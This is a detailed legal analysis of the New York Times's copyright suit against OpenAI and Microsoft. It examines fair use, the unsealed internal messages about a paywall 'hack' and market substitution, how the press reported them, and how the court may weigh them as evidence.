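# Paywall evidence in New York Times v. OpenAI and what it does to the fair use defense

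## The lawsuit and the law behind it

The New York Times Company is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner, for copying its articles without permission to build AI products. On September 17, 2026, a largely unredacted brief from the case became public. Press accounts quote internal messages from the brief, including an exchange about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". A paywall limits an article's full text to subscribers or to readers within a free allowance. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, an article for the trade publication Digiday, that the material could lead to more lawsuits against AI firms and strengthen publishers in licensing talks.

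Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, and most of OpenAI's answer to the suit depends on it. The company denies that it bypassed paywalls.

### Who is suing whom

The Times filed its complaint on December 27, 2023. In a draft amended complaint from June 2026, The New York Times (2026) describes months of negotiation with both companies that ended without a deal. OpenAI describes the talks as good-faith and says on its running page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, that it learned of the suit by reading the newspaper.

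Other publishers sued too. The Daily News group, eight papers that include the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, filed in April 2024. The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which operates Mother Jones and Reveal, also sued that year. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and Mashable, sued OpenAI in April 2025. Together with the Times, these publishers are the News plaintiffs. According to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, they assert rights in more than 10.8 million works. The Times alone accounts for 6,030,928 articles, published between 1928 and 2024.

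The Times introduced its metered paywall in 2011 and relies largely on subscription revenue, so messages about getting around the paywall bear directly on its business. Those messages are less useful to a plaintiff such as The Intercept, which raises money from member contributions.

In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to District Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). This procedure, called multidistrict litigation, puts related federal suits before one judge for the stages before trial. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over the exchange of evidence. The docket, number 25-md-3143, also includes suits by book authors, among them one that the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, filed in September 2023. The authors have their own motions, but OpenAI relies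 on many of the same arguments against both groups.

### Which claims survive

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute and adapt a work. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless a defense applies. The owner has to show a valid copyright and copying of protected expression, which means the wording and arrangement of an article, not the facts it reports. A newspaper that learns of a mayor's resignation from a rival's scoop may report the resignation but may not reprint the rival's story.

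The Times began with a wider set of claims than it has now:

| Claim | What the Times alleged | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | OpenAI and Microsoft themselves copied Times articles | Alive |
| Vicarious infringement | Microsoft and several OpenAI companies controlled and profited from copying by other defendants | Alive |
| Contributory infringement | The defendants knowingly helped others infringe | Ended August 2026 |
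| Section 1202(b)(1) | OpenAI removed copyright notices, titles and similar information | Alive against OpenAI |
| Unfair competition | The defendants misappropriated the Times's work | Ended April 2025 |
| Trademark dilution | Chatbots attached the Times's name to inaccurate text | Ended August 2026 |

Stein first narrowed the Times, Daily News and Center for Investigative Reporting suits on April 4, 2025, but let the core of each go forward. OpenAI had argued that claims over copying more than three years before the complaints came too late. Stein ruled that it had not shown that the Times and the Daily News group knew of the copying, or should have known, by the cutoff dates in December 2020 and April 2021. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, he dismissed the unfair competition claims for good, along with the Center's claim that ChatGPT's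 summaries were unlawful abridgments of its articles. He rejected the abridgment claim because two texts that share only facts and ideas are not similar in the sense copyright law requires, and OpenAI still cites that reasoning.

The same ruling let the Daily News group and the Center keep their claims against OpenAI under section 1202(b)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans removing copyright notices and similar information. It dismissed the Times's own claim without prejudice, meaning that the Times could try again, and the claim is back in the 2026 draft complaint. The ruling also dismissed the section 1202 claims against Microsoft in all three suits.

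The contributory infringement claims failed for a different reason. Contributory infringement makes a company liable for infringement by someone else, in this case ChatGPT users who obtained copied text. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music, the Supreme Court ruled out the publishers' theory that the defendants had materially contributed to their users' infringement. The publishers then dropped that theory, along with their trademark dilution claims. The Times and the Daily News group tried to replace that theory with allegations that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's copying and supplied OpenAI with services tailored to infringement.

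On August 6, 2026, Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News group amend their complaints because they had not shown good cause, according to an order quoted in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Stein dismissed the abandoned claims with prejudice, so the two plaintiffs cannot revive them. In a companion order, he also dismissed Ziff Davis's active claims with prejudice, but left Ziff Davis free to refile the claims about newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, that he had earlier put on hold.

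None of the Times's claims is about the paywall itself. Section 1201 of the DMCA bans circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, but the Times appears never to have sued under it. Its June 2026 draft keeps a numbered heading even for counts that Stein or the Times had already dropped, and none of those headings is for section 1201. IPWatchdog's account of the 2025 ruling also mentions DMCA claims only under section 1202. Ziff Davis did sue under section 1201, over robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated crawlers should not fetch, but Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025.

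The Times therefore cannot win damages for circumvention on its present complaint, whatever the internal messages show. It can still use the messages as evidence on other questions, especially fair use and whether any infringement was willful. The complaint does discuss the paywall as part of the harm. The Times argues that people who can get its journalism through a chatbot, without hitting the paywall or paying, will often do so.

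### Fair use and its four factors

Fair use is an affirmative defense, so once the copyright owner proves infringement, the defendant has to prove that the copying was fair. Judges weigh four factors together under 17 U.S.C. § 107, which doesn't set how much each one counts.

*Purpose and character of the use.* Courts consider whether the copier uses the work for a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, and whether the copier makes money from it. Quoting a paragraph of a novel to show what is wrong with it is transformative, but posting the same paragraph on a website for visitors to enjoy is not.

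*Nature of the copied work.* Creative works get stronger protection than factual ones, so a short story is harder to copy lawfully than a television schedule. OpenAI has found a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics among the works in the suit.

*Amount taken.* Copying two sentences from a long feature is easier to defend than copying the whole feature. But a legitimate purpose sometimes requires copying the whole work. Google scanned entire books to make them searchable and showed readers only snippets. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Stein, ruled in 2015 that this was fair use.

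*Effect on the market.* Market harm counts against fair use when a product substitutes for the original, meaning that it meets demand the original would have met. Someone who sells cheap photocopies of a textbook takes sales that the publisher would have made. A harsh review may cost the publisher more, but that loss does not count because nobody reads the review in place of the textbook.

The list of fair use factors is not exhaustive, and none of them covers how the copier obtained the work. The argument over the paywall messages starts from that omission.

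The burden of proof matters most on the market factor. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its main brief in the news cases, faults the publishers for offering no empirical analysis showing that ChatGPT reduced their web traffic. The publishers reply that they don't need one, because the defendants must prove the absence of harm to both existing and potential markets. If the publishers are right and the evidence is inconclusive, they win on this factor.

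In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted fair use defenses for training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Their rulings do not bind Stein. The Times argues that those plaintiffs, unlike the newspapers, never showed AI output competing with their products, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*.

### Training and grounding

The publishers object to two kinds of copying, and a court could find one fair and the other not.

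Training is the use of copied text to set a language model's parameters before release. OpenAI used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of billions of web pages, and datasets it built from other websites. Some of the pages were news articles. OpenAI says the purpose was to extract general patterns of language and facts about the world, and that the model then writes new text.

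Grounding happens later, when a user asks a question and the system fetches pages or search snippets to build its answer from. ChatGPT's version, which OpenAI calls Browse, dates from early 2023. If a user asks when the Museum of Modern Art opens today, the software turns the question into a search query, adding the city and the date, and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing returns links with short snippets. The model picks the pages that look relevant, requests their content, takes an excerpt from each and writes an answer with links to the sources.

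Some of OpenAI's best arguments about training do not carry over to Browse. More than 95 percent of the Times articles in the suit appeared before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981, so the company calls them old news and argues that using them cannot reduce demand for today's paper. Browse is meant to supply information too recent for the model's training data, so the articles it uses are more likely to be ones that publishers are still selling.

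OpenAI also argues that Browse collects facts, which nobody owns, and that users never see the excerpts themselves. It adds that in more than 96 percent of the alleged instances of copying, the software received only a Bing snippet and never requested the page from the publisher's site. By that count, fewer than 4 percent of the instances could involve a paywall, and the figure doesn't show how many of them do.

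At least one outside party has asked Stein to consider training and fetching web pages separately. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, considers training the models behind ChatGPT likely fair, and retrieving web pages and reproducing them in answers likely unfair, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The date and purpose of the paywall messages therefore matter, because a trick for collecting training articles would bear on a different defense than one for fetching today's front page.

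### What each side asked for in September

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the News plaintiffs all moved for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. A judge may grant it only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law entitles the moving side to win. The judge does not decide which witnesses to believe. If a reasonable jury could read the evidence either way on a point that affects the outcome, that point goes to trial. When both sides move, the judge considers each motion separately and gives the side opposing it the benefit of the doubt on the facts, so the judge can deny both motions.

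OpenAI asked Stein for three rulings. The first is that training on the articles was fair use. The second is that Browse's use of them was also fair use or, failing that, that the publishers gave an implied license for any copying before they blocked OpenAI's crawler. The third is a rejection of the section 1202 claim. OpenAI argues that its software was written to extract readable text from web pages and lost some copyright notices only as a side effect. Microsoft sought judgment on every claim against it in the Times and Daily News complaints.

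In a 92-page brief, the News plaintiffs asked Stein to find the defendants liable and reject their fair use defense. According to PPC Land, the brief is organized around five stages of copying: acquiring the articles, training, grounding, outputs, and a fifth that is entirely redacted in the public version. The plaintiffs also asked for a ruling that statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, be counted per article, not per newspaper issue. On their section 1202 claim, they asked for judgment on only three elements.

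The Times and the Daily News group limited their motion to articles with a close match in the defendants' data. A match is close if the copy contains at least 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Articles that don't meet both tests would go to a jury.

The publishers pressed their grounding and output claims against Microsoft alone, because they consider those claims against OpenAI unready until Stein resolves a request for sanctions. That request is apparently the motion described in Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI*. In it, the outlets accuse OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, allegations the company calls false. Browse is still before the court on OpenAI's motion, so Stein could hold that it was fair use or decline to, but the publishers have not yet asked him to find OpenAI liable for it.

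In early September, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training language models outweighs competitive harm to publishers. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright filings, reports in *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) that the publishers urged Stein to give the department's statement no weight, saying it ignored both the case record and the Copyright Office.

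### The October briefs and the wait for a ruling

The public record kept changing after the September disclosure. On October 6, Stein's court granted an OpenAI motion over a study the plaintiffs had cited. By OpenAI's account, the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they paid for the study, and the plaintiffs withdrew it. Ten days later, the publishers filed a second updated public version of their September brief, still with redactions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

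Both sides filed their oppositions on October 23. The publishers' 76-page brief argues that training and grounding do not put news to a new purpose, because both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. The publishers add that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news content to generalize, so the defendants had no justification for taking it. They reject the implied license argument on the grounds that copyright does not require owners to opt out, and that they had objected anyway through terms of use, blocks on crawlers and the lawsuits themselves. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes these arguments.

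In its 37-page opposition, OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls when it collected training data, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The company says it used Common Crawl data gathered under that archive's own robots.txt policy and applied a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. It also accuses the publishers of confusing training with Browse, and it disputes who owns or registered millions of the articles. The denial may help OpenAI less than it seems to. If the internal messages contradict it on a fact that matters, the usual result is a trial on that fact, which would defeat a motion by either side that depended on it.

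On November 6 Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside groups. News and entertainment organizations backed the plaintiffs, while technology trade groups, library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed OpenAI and Microsoft. The book authors' half of the litigation was fully briefed by late November and waiting for a hearing date, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

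According to the latest reports as of the start of December 2026, the summary judgment motions in the news cases are still undecided. The reports give no hearing date, though both defendants have asked for oral argument. In September, Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

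## What the unsealed records say

### How the messages became public

When the News plaintiffs filed their brief on September 4, most of its damaging passages were redacted. U.S. court filings are public unless a judge lets the parties withhold something, and *‘Doom Loop’* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology site 404 Media, reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had asked to keep this material sealed or redacted. The court released a much less redacted version on September 17, according to *The ‘largest theft of labor in human history’* (The Freelance, 2026), an item in the newsletter of a British journalists' union branch.

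Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, a trade group for online publishers, spotted the new version and posted it on X. The Financial Times, the Washington Post, 404 Media and the New York Times, a plaintiff in the case, all reported on it the same day, according to Constantin's *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (2026), an article for The Next Web. Some of the brief remains sealed, according to *Court Documents Show Microsoft and Open AI Know They're Killing the News* (2026), Sarah Scire's Nieman Lab article, reprinted in The Corvallis Advocate.

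The court released a brief, not the emails and memos themselves. In it, the publishers' lawyers quote sentences from internal documents and from depositions, where witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. The lawyers picked sentences that help their clients and added their own descriptions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, wrote that the company's models are "excellent at news". *Court Filing Shows OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions”*, an article by Walker (2026) for the news site Truthout, reports that the lawyers say this is because the models "trained on stolen news content", and that the defendants do not dispute it. Unlike Brockman's phrase, which is evidence, "stolen" is the lawyers' conclusion, and Stein has to decide whether it is right.

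Reporters then selected from the material the lawyers had chosen. The quotations below come from those press accounts, and the full messages may include paragraphs that nobody has quoted.

### The paywall exchange

A colleague told Brockman about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman answered "ah nice". Reporters quote nothing else from the exchange.

They describe it in different ways. Parekh (2026), in *New revelations in human & AI ‘Fair Use’ data tug of war*, a newsletter article that draws on the Times and Financial Times reports, keeps closest to the quoted words. Bruell (2026), in *Tech Companies’ Staff Knew Their AI Tools Posed ‘Existential Threat’ to Publishers*, an article for The Wall Street Journal, refers to employees in the plural. The other two go further:

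| Account | What OpenAI's employees did, in that account |
|---|---|
| Parekh | A staffer told Brockman about the hack |
| Bruell | Employees "discussed opportunities to skirt" news sites' paywalls |
| Koebler | OpenAI "created" the hack |
| The Corvallis Advocate | Employees "went out of their way to evade" paywalls in order to scrape websites |

The quoted words support only Parekh's version. The quotation begins at "a hack" and leaves out the colleague's verb, so the full sentence could have been "I wrote a hack", "we need a hack" or "someone online posted a hack". Koebler adds who made the hack, and the Corvallis Advocate adds its purpose. Both may be relying on parts of the brief that they do not quote, but the only support either one offers is the exchange with Brockman.

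None of the four descriptions includes a date, and Brockman's involvement hardly narrows it down because he helped found OpenAI in 2015. They don't include the colleague's name or job title, although it would matter a good deal whether the person's job was to gather training data or the person worked in an unrelated department. They also omit the method, and "hack" could mean a browser trick that lets one person read one more article or a program that fetches thousands of full texts. Also missing is whether anyone used the hack, on how many articles, and whether any of the text ended up in a training dataset or in Browse.

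Brockman's other messages suggest that the paywall may have been an obstacle to small-scale testing. He liked to test OpenAI's models by giving them part of a Times article and letting them continue it, which requires the text of some articles. This is a guess, but the published words fit it about as well as they fit large-scale collection. They would also fit an employee who had used up the month's free articles and wanted to keep reading.

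On any of these readings, someone at OpenAI knew of a way past the Times's paywall and told one of the company's founders, who seemed pleased. That is awkward for a company that denies bypassing paywalls, but it contradicts the denial only if somebody used the hack to collect articles.

The brief may contain more about paywalls. Bruell writes of "news sites' paywalls", which suggests that employees discussed publishers other than the Times. But reporters appear to have quoted only one exchange about paywalls, the one with Brockman.

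OpenAI says on its page about the case that the Times demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations because they might include people trying to use the chatbot to get around the Times's paywall. OpenAI fought the demand, and says it has since complied with the court's order. The conversations could show what ChatGPT gave to readers who had not paid, but not how OpenAI obtained the articles.

OpenAI did not need to get around the paywall to obtain many of the articles. According to Walker, the brief describes how the company obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, from the *New York Times* Annotated Corpus. This research collection is licensed only for non-commercial use. If OpenAI used those articles to build a commercial product, the publishers can complain that it broke the license, but that complaint does not involve the paywall.

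### What OpenAI's staff wrote about publishers

Much more of the quoted material concerns what AI products do to publishers than how OpenAI got the articles. Employees at the two companies acknowledged "for years" that AI tools trained on news would probably replace publishers, according to the summary in Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*. The messages with known dates run from 2020 to February 2024, though the earliest is not specifically about news.

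That earliest message is a memo by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, a rival AI company. He sent it to Brockman and to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about two years before the release of ChatGPT. By Parekh's account, Clark expected more and more of OpenAI's systems to "substitute for the labor" of the people who shape a society's culture. He warned that the company would become a symbol of Silicon Valley barging into other parts of life and "leaving a mess on the carpet". His warning about labor applies to novelists and musicians as much as reporters. Although copyright protects an article from copying, it does not protect its author from competition. The memo is mainly useful to the publishers as evidence of how early OpenAI's leaders heard such a warning.

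In February 2023, at about the time OpenAI introduced Browse, one of its engineers remarked that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click". Parekh gives the date. Koebler presents the same sentence as testimony, but the Times did not sue until December 2023, so it cannot have been testimony in February. Perhaps the engineer wrote it then and confirmed it under oath later. The remark reads as a prediction, and traffic figures are better evidence of whether it came true.

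Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote two of the most widely quoted lines. In a June 2023 memo, he wrote that AI posed an "existential threat" to publishers. In February 2024, he called AI products "largely substitutive, period" and expected the effect to grow as the technology improved. Davies and Guaglione join these remarks in a single sentence, as does Katz (2026) in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, an article for TheWrap. Neither article indicates that the remarks were made eight months apart.

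The gap matters because the two remarks are relevant to a copyright case in different ways. A publisher's survival can be at risk for reasons that copyright law ignores. If people ask a chatbot who won an election instead of opening a newspaper's website, the newspaper loses readers, but copyright doesn't protect the fact they were looking for. The February 2024 remark bears more directly on the fourth fair use factor because it is about substitution. Turley also wrote it within about two months of the Times's complaint, when he had good reason to know that lawyers might read his messages.

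Even so, it is unclear from the quoted words what the products substitute for. Turley may have meant that ChatGPT replaces the article, the visit to the publisher's website, or a Google search. The publishers read such warnings broadly and, according to Katz, argue that they show OpenAI and Microsoft knew their products would compete with the journalism that went into them.

In his comments on news, Brockman described what the models could do. He told colleagues that "every time i do any generative stuff on NYT" the model seemed to "predict the next sentence pretty well". In another message, he wrote that when he stopped partway through a sentence from a Times article, the model would "complete the sentence on point". The Corvallis Advocate quotes both messages without dates.

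A language model works by predicting what text comes next, so a model that correctly finishes a sentence from the Times may have memorized the article or may have learned how newspapers write. Plenty of people could finish "A spokesman for the mayor declined to" without having seen the story. "Pretty well" and "on point" could describe an exact match or a plausible ending, and only an exact match would be regurgitation, which means repeating a source word for word. The messages are stronger evidence that OpenAI's president noticed how good the models were at news and thought it worth telling people than that the models regurgitated articles.

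The word "gazillions" also comes from the brief. Davies and Guaglione report, without naming anyone, that executives used it to describe the money at stake in commercializing AI models. The word is relevant to whether the use was commercial, which is part of the first fair use factor, but it adds little because no one disputes that OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions.

### The Microsoft memos

Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote the phrases that many news stories used in their headlines. In a 2023 document he predicted that millions of people would soon consider the "hoovering up" of their work to be "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". He added that almost none of them had intended their work for this use and that nobody was paying them for it. According to Constantin, he wrote in another document that it might be the "largest theft of labor in human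 history". This second phrase appears to be Hecht's own opinion, though a tentative one, rather than a prediction of what the public would think.

Some press coverage dropped those qualifications. Dent's (2026) Engadget headline, *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'*, turns the tentative remark into a flat statement. Walker quotes Hecht as writing that "no one intended" this use of their work, but the fuller quotation reads "almost no one". Walker also attributes the words to Microsoft as a whole. The opening sentence of CNA's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026) presents "an astonishing theft" as an allegation by the Times. The lawyers put the phrase at the top of their brief, but a Microsoft employee wrote it.

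OpenAI scraped more than 10 million articles, nearly a third of them from the Times, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026). The Times accounts for more than half of the works that the News plaintiffs assert in the suit, but the two counts may measure different things, since a publisher can assert rights in an article that the defendants say they never copied.

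In the "doom loop" document, the author wrote that Microsoft's "AI content strategy" had started a loop that would harm both the company's models and "the entire web". The author reasoned that Microsoft's AI products depend on publishers' articles, but when the products answer a question themselves, fewer people visit the publishers' sites, and the publishers lose advertising revenue and possible subscribers. With less money, publishers would produce less, and the models would have fewer good articles to draw on. The author called it "highly unusual" for a product to threaten the "economic foundations of its essential suppliers". The plaintiffs support the point with Microsoft's own figures on how often users click through to news sites.

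Bruell attributes this document to Hecht and dates it to soon after the Times sued. Davies and Guaglione attribute it to "a Microsoft executive", and the Corvallis Advocate calls it an internal Microsoft document without naming an author. It is also unclear who called large language models "a product that destroys its supply chain". Parekh attributes the phrase to Hecht. AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* (2026) credits an unnamed executive, while Koebler and the Corvallis Advocate say it comes from a policy document.

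Who wrote the material affects how much it hurts Microsoft. If Hecht wrote all of it, the company can present the remarks about the doom loop, the supply chain and theft as the views of one outspoken researcher. That argument is harder to make if some of the material comes from a policy document that other people approved. The accounts do not establish whether Hecht wrote all of it, who read the documents, or what those readers did about them.

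Other Microsoft staff may have had similar worries. According to the Corvallis Advocate, internal communications described a "real risk" that generative AI would disrupt the jobs of "the very people who generated the data" behind the models. Bruell quotes an unnamed Microsoft researcher, possibly Hecht again, who told colleagues that paying content creators was "in the best interest of my employer, of my country".

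Most of these remarks concern economics or fairness, but one attributed to Hecht addresses the legal defense directly. He wrote that a court victory would turn fair use into "a complete mockery". Parekh, who reports the line, gives no date for it. Hecht is a research scientist at Microsoft, and his opinion on how a court should apply a statute does not bind the company or Stein.

### How the companies replied

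Microsoft has distanced itself from Hecht. According to the Corvallis Advocate, a spokesperson told Scire that Hecht was speaking for himself and not for Microsoft, and that his comments were "not a legal analysis". In court, Microsoft described Hecht as a research academic who also works at Northwestern University and was not a decision-maker. It said it employed him "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives", according to Parekh, who considers this a real defense.

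This answer is reasonable but limited. Companies do hire people to argue against their plans, and Constantin, whose article is otherwise hard on Microsoft, notes that Hecht is neither a board member nor the chief executive. But in the reply as reported, Microsoft addresses only Hecht's standing in the company and does not deny that he wrote the memos or explain why his account of the economics was wrong. The reply also has no bearing on the paywall exchange, which took place at OpenAI and involved its president, Brockman, whom OpenAI would have trouble describing as an employee with no say in decisions.

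The Corvallis Advocate prints no comment from OpenAI. On its page about the case, OpenAI says that the claims against it "continue proving not to hold up under scrutiny", but that remark concerns the orders of August 6, six weeks before the messages came out. The closest OpenAI has come to replying about the paywall is the denial in its October 23 brief.

The denial is consistent with the exchange, since someone may have found a hack that OpenAI never used to build a dataset. As reported, the denial also covers only the collection of training data, which leaves open whether employees got past the paywall for other reasons, such as testing a model or developing Browse.

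### Digiday's headline and its experts

On September 21, four days after the unsealing, Digiday published the article by Davies and Guaglione under the headline "Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense". Because "eviscerates" is in quotation marks, readers would most naturally conclude that an expert had looked at the paywall messages and said they destroy OpenAI's main defense.

The expert was Alan Chapell, founder of the privacy and technology consulting firm Chapell and Associates, and he seems to have been talking about something else. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article on the news site The Media Copilot, reports that he was responding to Turley's description of OpenAI's products as substitutive. He called that apparent admission "difficult to walk back" and said that it "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". The Media Copilot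 drafted the article with AI and had an editor revise it, so it is not an ideal source for who said what, but it quotes Chapell at greater length than the headline does and ties his words to a particular remark.

If that account is right, the headline departed from Chapell's opinion by dropping "likely" and by applying the verb to the paywall instead of to substitution. The summary at the top of Digiday's article fits Abu-Fadel's version better. None of its five points mentions a paywall. They cover Turley's remarks, the doom loop, Brockman on the models' skill with news, Microsoft's click-through figures, and testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

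Chapell told Digiday that OpenAI would have a more serious problem if there were evidence of deliberate paywall circumvention, Abu-Fadel reports. The published messages fall short of showing deliberate circumvention, because they include a colleague's mention of a hack but no sign that anyone used it.

Digiday's other interviewees mostly thought the documents helped the Times on market harm. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, said Nadella's testimony strengthened the argument that AI products can substitute for publishers' work. David Buttle, founder of the publisher licensing coalition Spur, thought the defendants' own conduct showed that news content has a market price. Both represent publishers who would gain from a ruling against OpenAI, which is a reason to give their predictions less weight than their arguments.

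Another, more reserved lawyer told Digiday that the documents were damaging but did not completely change the case, because courts have still treated some AI training as transformative. The California rulings of June 2025 are examples. A judge who accepts that reasoning could believe every message in the brief and still find that training on the articles was fair use.

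## What weight the court can give internal messages

Before Stein can rely on a message, the publishers have to show that it is admissible. The message then has to prove something that matters to a claim or a defense. The exchange about the paywall hack is probably admissible, but the publishers will have more trouble showing that it proves something that matters.

### Getting a message into evidence

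Before trial, each side has to give the other relevant documents in a process called discovery. The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. In January 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to shield its messages with lawyers about deleting pirated data. He said they might be privileged but that it was "not a good look" for the company to have wavered on its position, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). A chat about a newspaper's paywall would be privileged only if someone in it was giving or seeking legal advice.

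The likelier objection is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as evidence that its contents are true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody could cross-examine the speaker when the statement was made. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes this bar when one side offers the other side's own statements. Under part (D), an employee's statement counts as the employer's if the employee made it while employed there and it concerns a matter within the scope of the job, even if the employer didn't approve it. The rule would cover a delivery driver's admission that he ran a red light, but not his opinion of the company's tax returns, because they are outside the scope of his job.

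In *United States v. Rioux* (1996), the Second Circuit held that the rule does not require the speaker to be the final decision-maker, but the speaker must have advised on the decisions in question or played some other significant part in them.

Brockman's reply, "ah nice", is easy to admit against OpenAI because a president's job covers most of what a company does. The colleague's message is harder to admit because press accounts don't identify who sent it. If the colleague collected training data, the message falls within the scope of that job. OpenAI could object if the colleague was a recruiter, and the publishers could not use the message alone to prove what the job was.

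They have two answers to that objection. They could offer the colleague's words only to show that Brockman heard about a hack, which is not hearsay because it doesn't depend on whether the hack existed. They could also argue that Brockman adopted the statement, since part (B) of the rule covers statements that a party has accepted as true. His two-word reply is weak evidence that he did, but his being pleased about the hack suggests he believed it existed.

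When fairness requires it, Rule 106 lets OpenAI insist that the rest of a conversation be introduced as evidence alongside the publishers' excerpt. Stein can therefore see what came before "a hack", even though newspaper readers cannot.

### Brockman, Turley and Hecht

A speaker's position also affects how much weight a statement carries once the judge admits it. Brockman could approve a project or stop it, so his reaction is better evidence of OpenAI's attitude than a junior engineer's would be. His authority does not show that he had firsthand knowledge of how the company collected articles.

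The publishers may learn more from the journal of OpenAI's president. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI on March 9, 2026, to give portions of it to the newspapers and authors. Rule 801(d)(2) can apply to a statement no one else has read, so his private notes about company business can count against OpenAI much as his messages do. A dated entry could help explain an undated chat, although none of the reporting connects the journal to the paywall.

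Turley's remarks on substitution concern the product he ran, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that they fell outside his job. He was also well placed to know how people used ChatGPT. A jury could give his opinion real weight if he based it on usage data, but much less if he was guessing. OpenAI can call him to testify about what he based it on.

Hecht's memos may be admissible even if, as Microsoft says, he was a research academic who made no decisions. Under *Rioux*, a court can admit an adviser's statements. Microsoft also says it employed him to offer divergent views, which makes it hard to argue that writing them was outside his job. Microsoft's description of his role is more useful for arguing that the memos deserve little weight, because a company can employ someone to offer divergent views without agreeing with them.

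The memos are also much more useful against Microsoft than against OpenAI. An employee's statement is admissible against that employee's employer, and no published account describes Hecht as an OpenAI employee. To use "largest theft of labor" as proof of what OpenAI did, the publishers need another exception to the hearsay rule. At a trial against both companies, OpenAI could ask Stein to tell jurors to consider the memos only against Microsoft.

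Rule 801(d)(2) admits opinions, so the word "theft" in a message is not inadmissible just because it expresses an opinion. But under Rule 403, a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A scientist's view that a Microsoft victory would make a mockery of fair use is a good candidate for exclusion, because jurors would hear an opinion on a legal question and learn no facts from it. The risk of prejudice is smaller at summary judgment, where there is no jury.

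### What an admitted message proves

Messages are good evidence of what people knew and wanted, but weaker evidence of what they did. Courts do sometimes infer an act from an intention. In *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), a man had written in letters that he planned to travel with someone named Hillmon, and the Supreme Court allowed the letters as evidence that he had gone. Brockman, by contrast, was welcoming a piece of news rather than announcing a plan.

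To prove how OpenAI obtained the articles, the publishers would need evidence beyond the exchange that someone used the hack to collect them, such as crawler code, server logs or the colleague's testimony. They would also have to identify the articles, because copyright protects each work separately and a general remark about "nytimes" doesn't identify any of them.

The publishers' text-matching tests can show that a particular article is in the defendants' data, but not how OpenAI got it. A matching copy could have come from Common Crawl, a licensed archive or a page that the Times left open to everyone. The exchange mentions a method of getting articles but doesn't identify any, and nothing in the published material connects that method to the articles the tests matched. Knowledge can still matter by itself, notably to whether any infringement was willful.

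### Which questions belong to a jury

*Google v. Oracle* (2021) governs how judges and juries divide a fair use case. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java platform for its Android phone software. A jury found the copying fair, an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court ruled for Google. The Court held that whether a use is fair is ultimately a legal question for judges, who need not defer to a jury's answer. Juries decide the disputed facts relevant to that question, such as how much the defendant copied and whether the copying harmed the market for the original.

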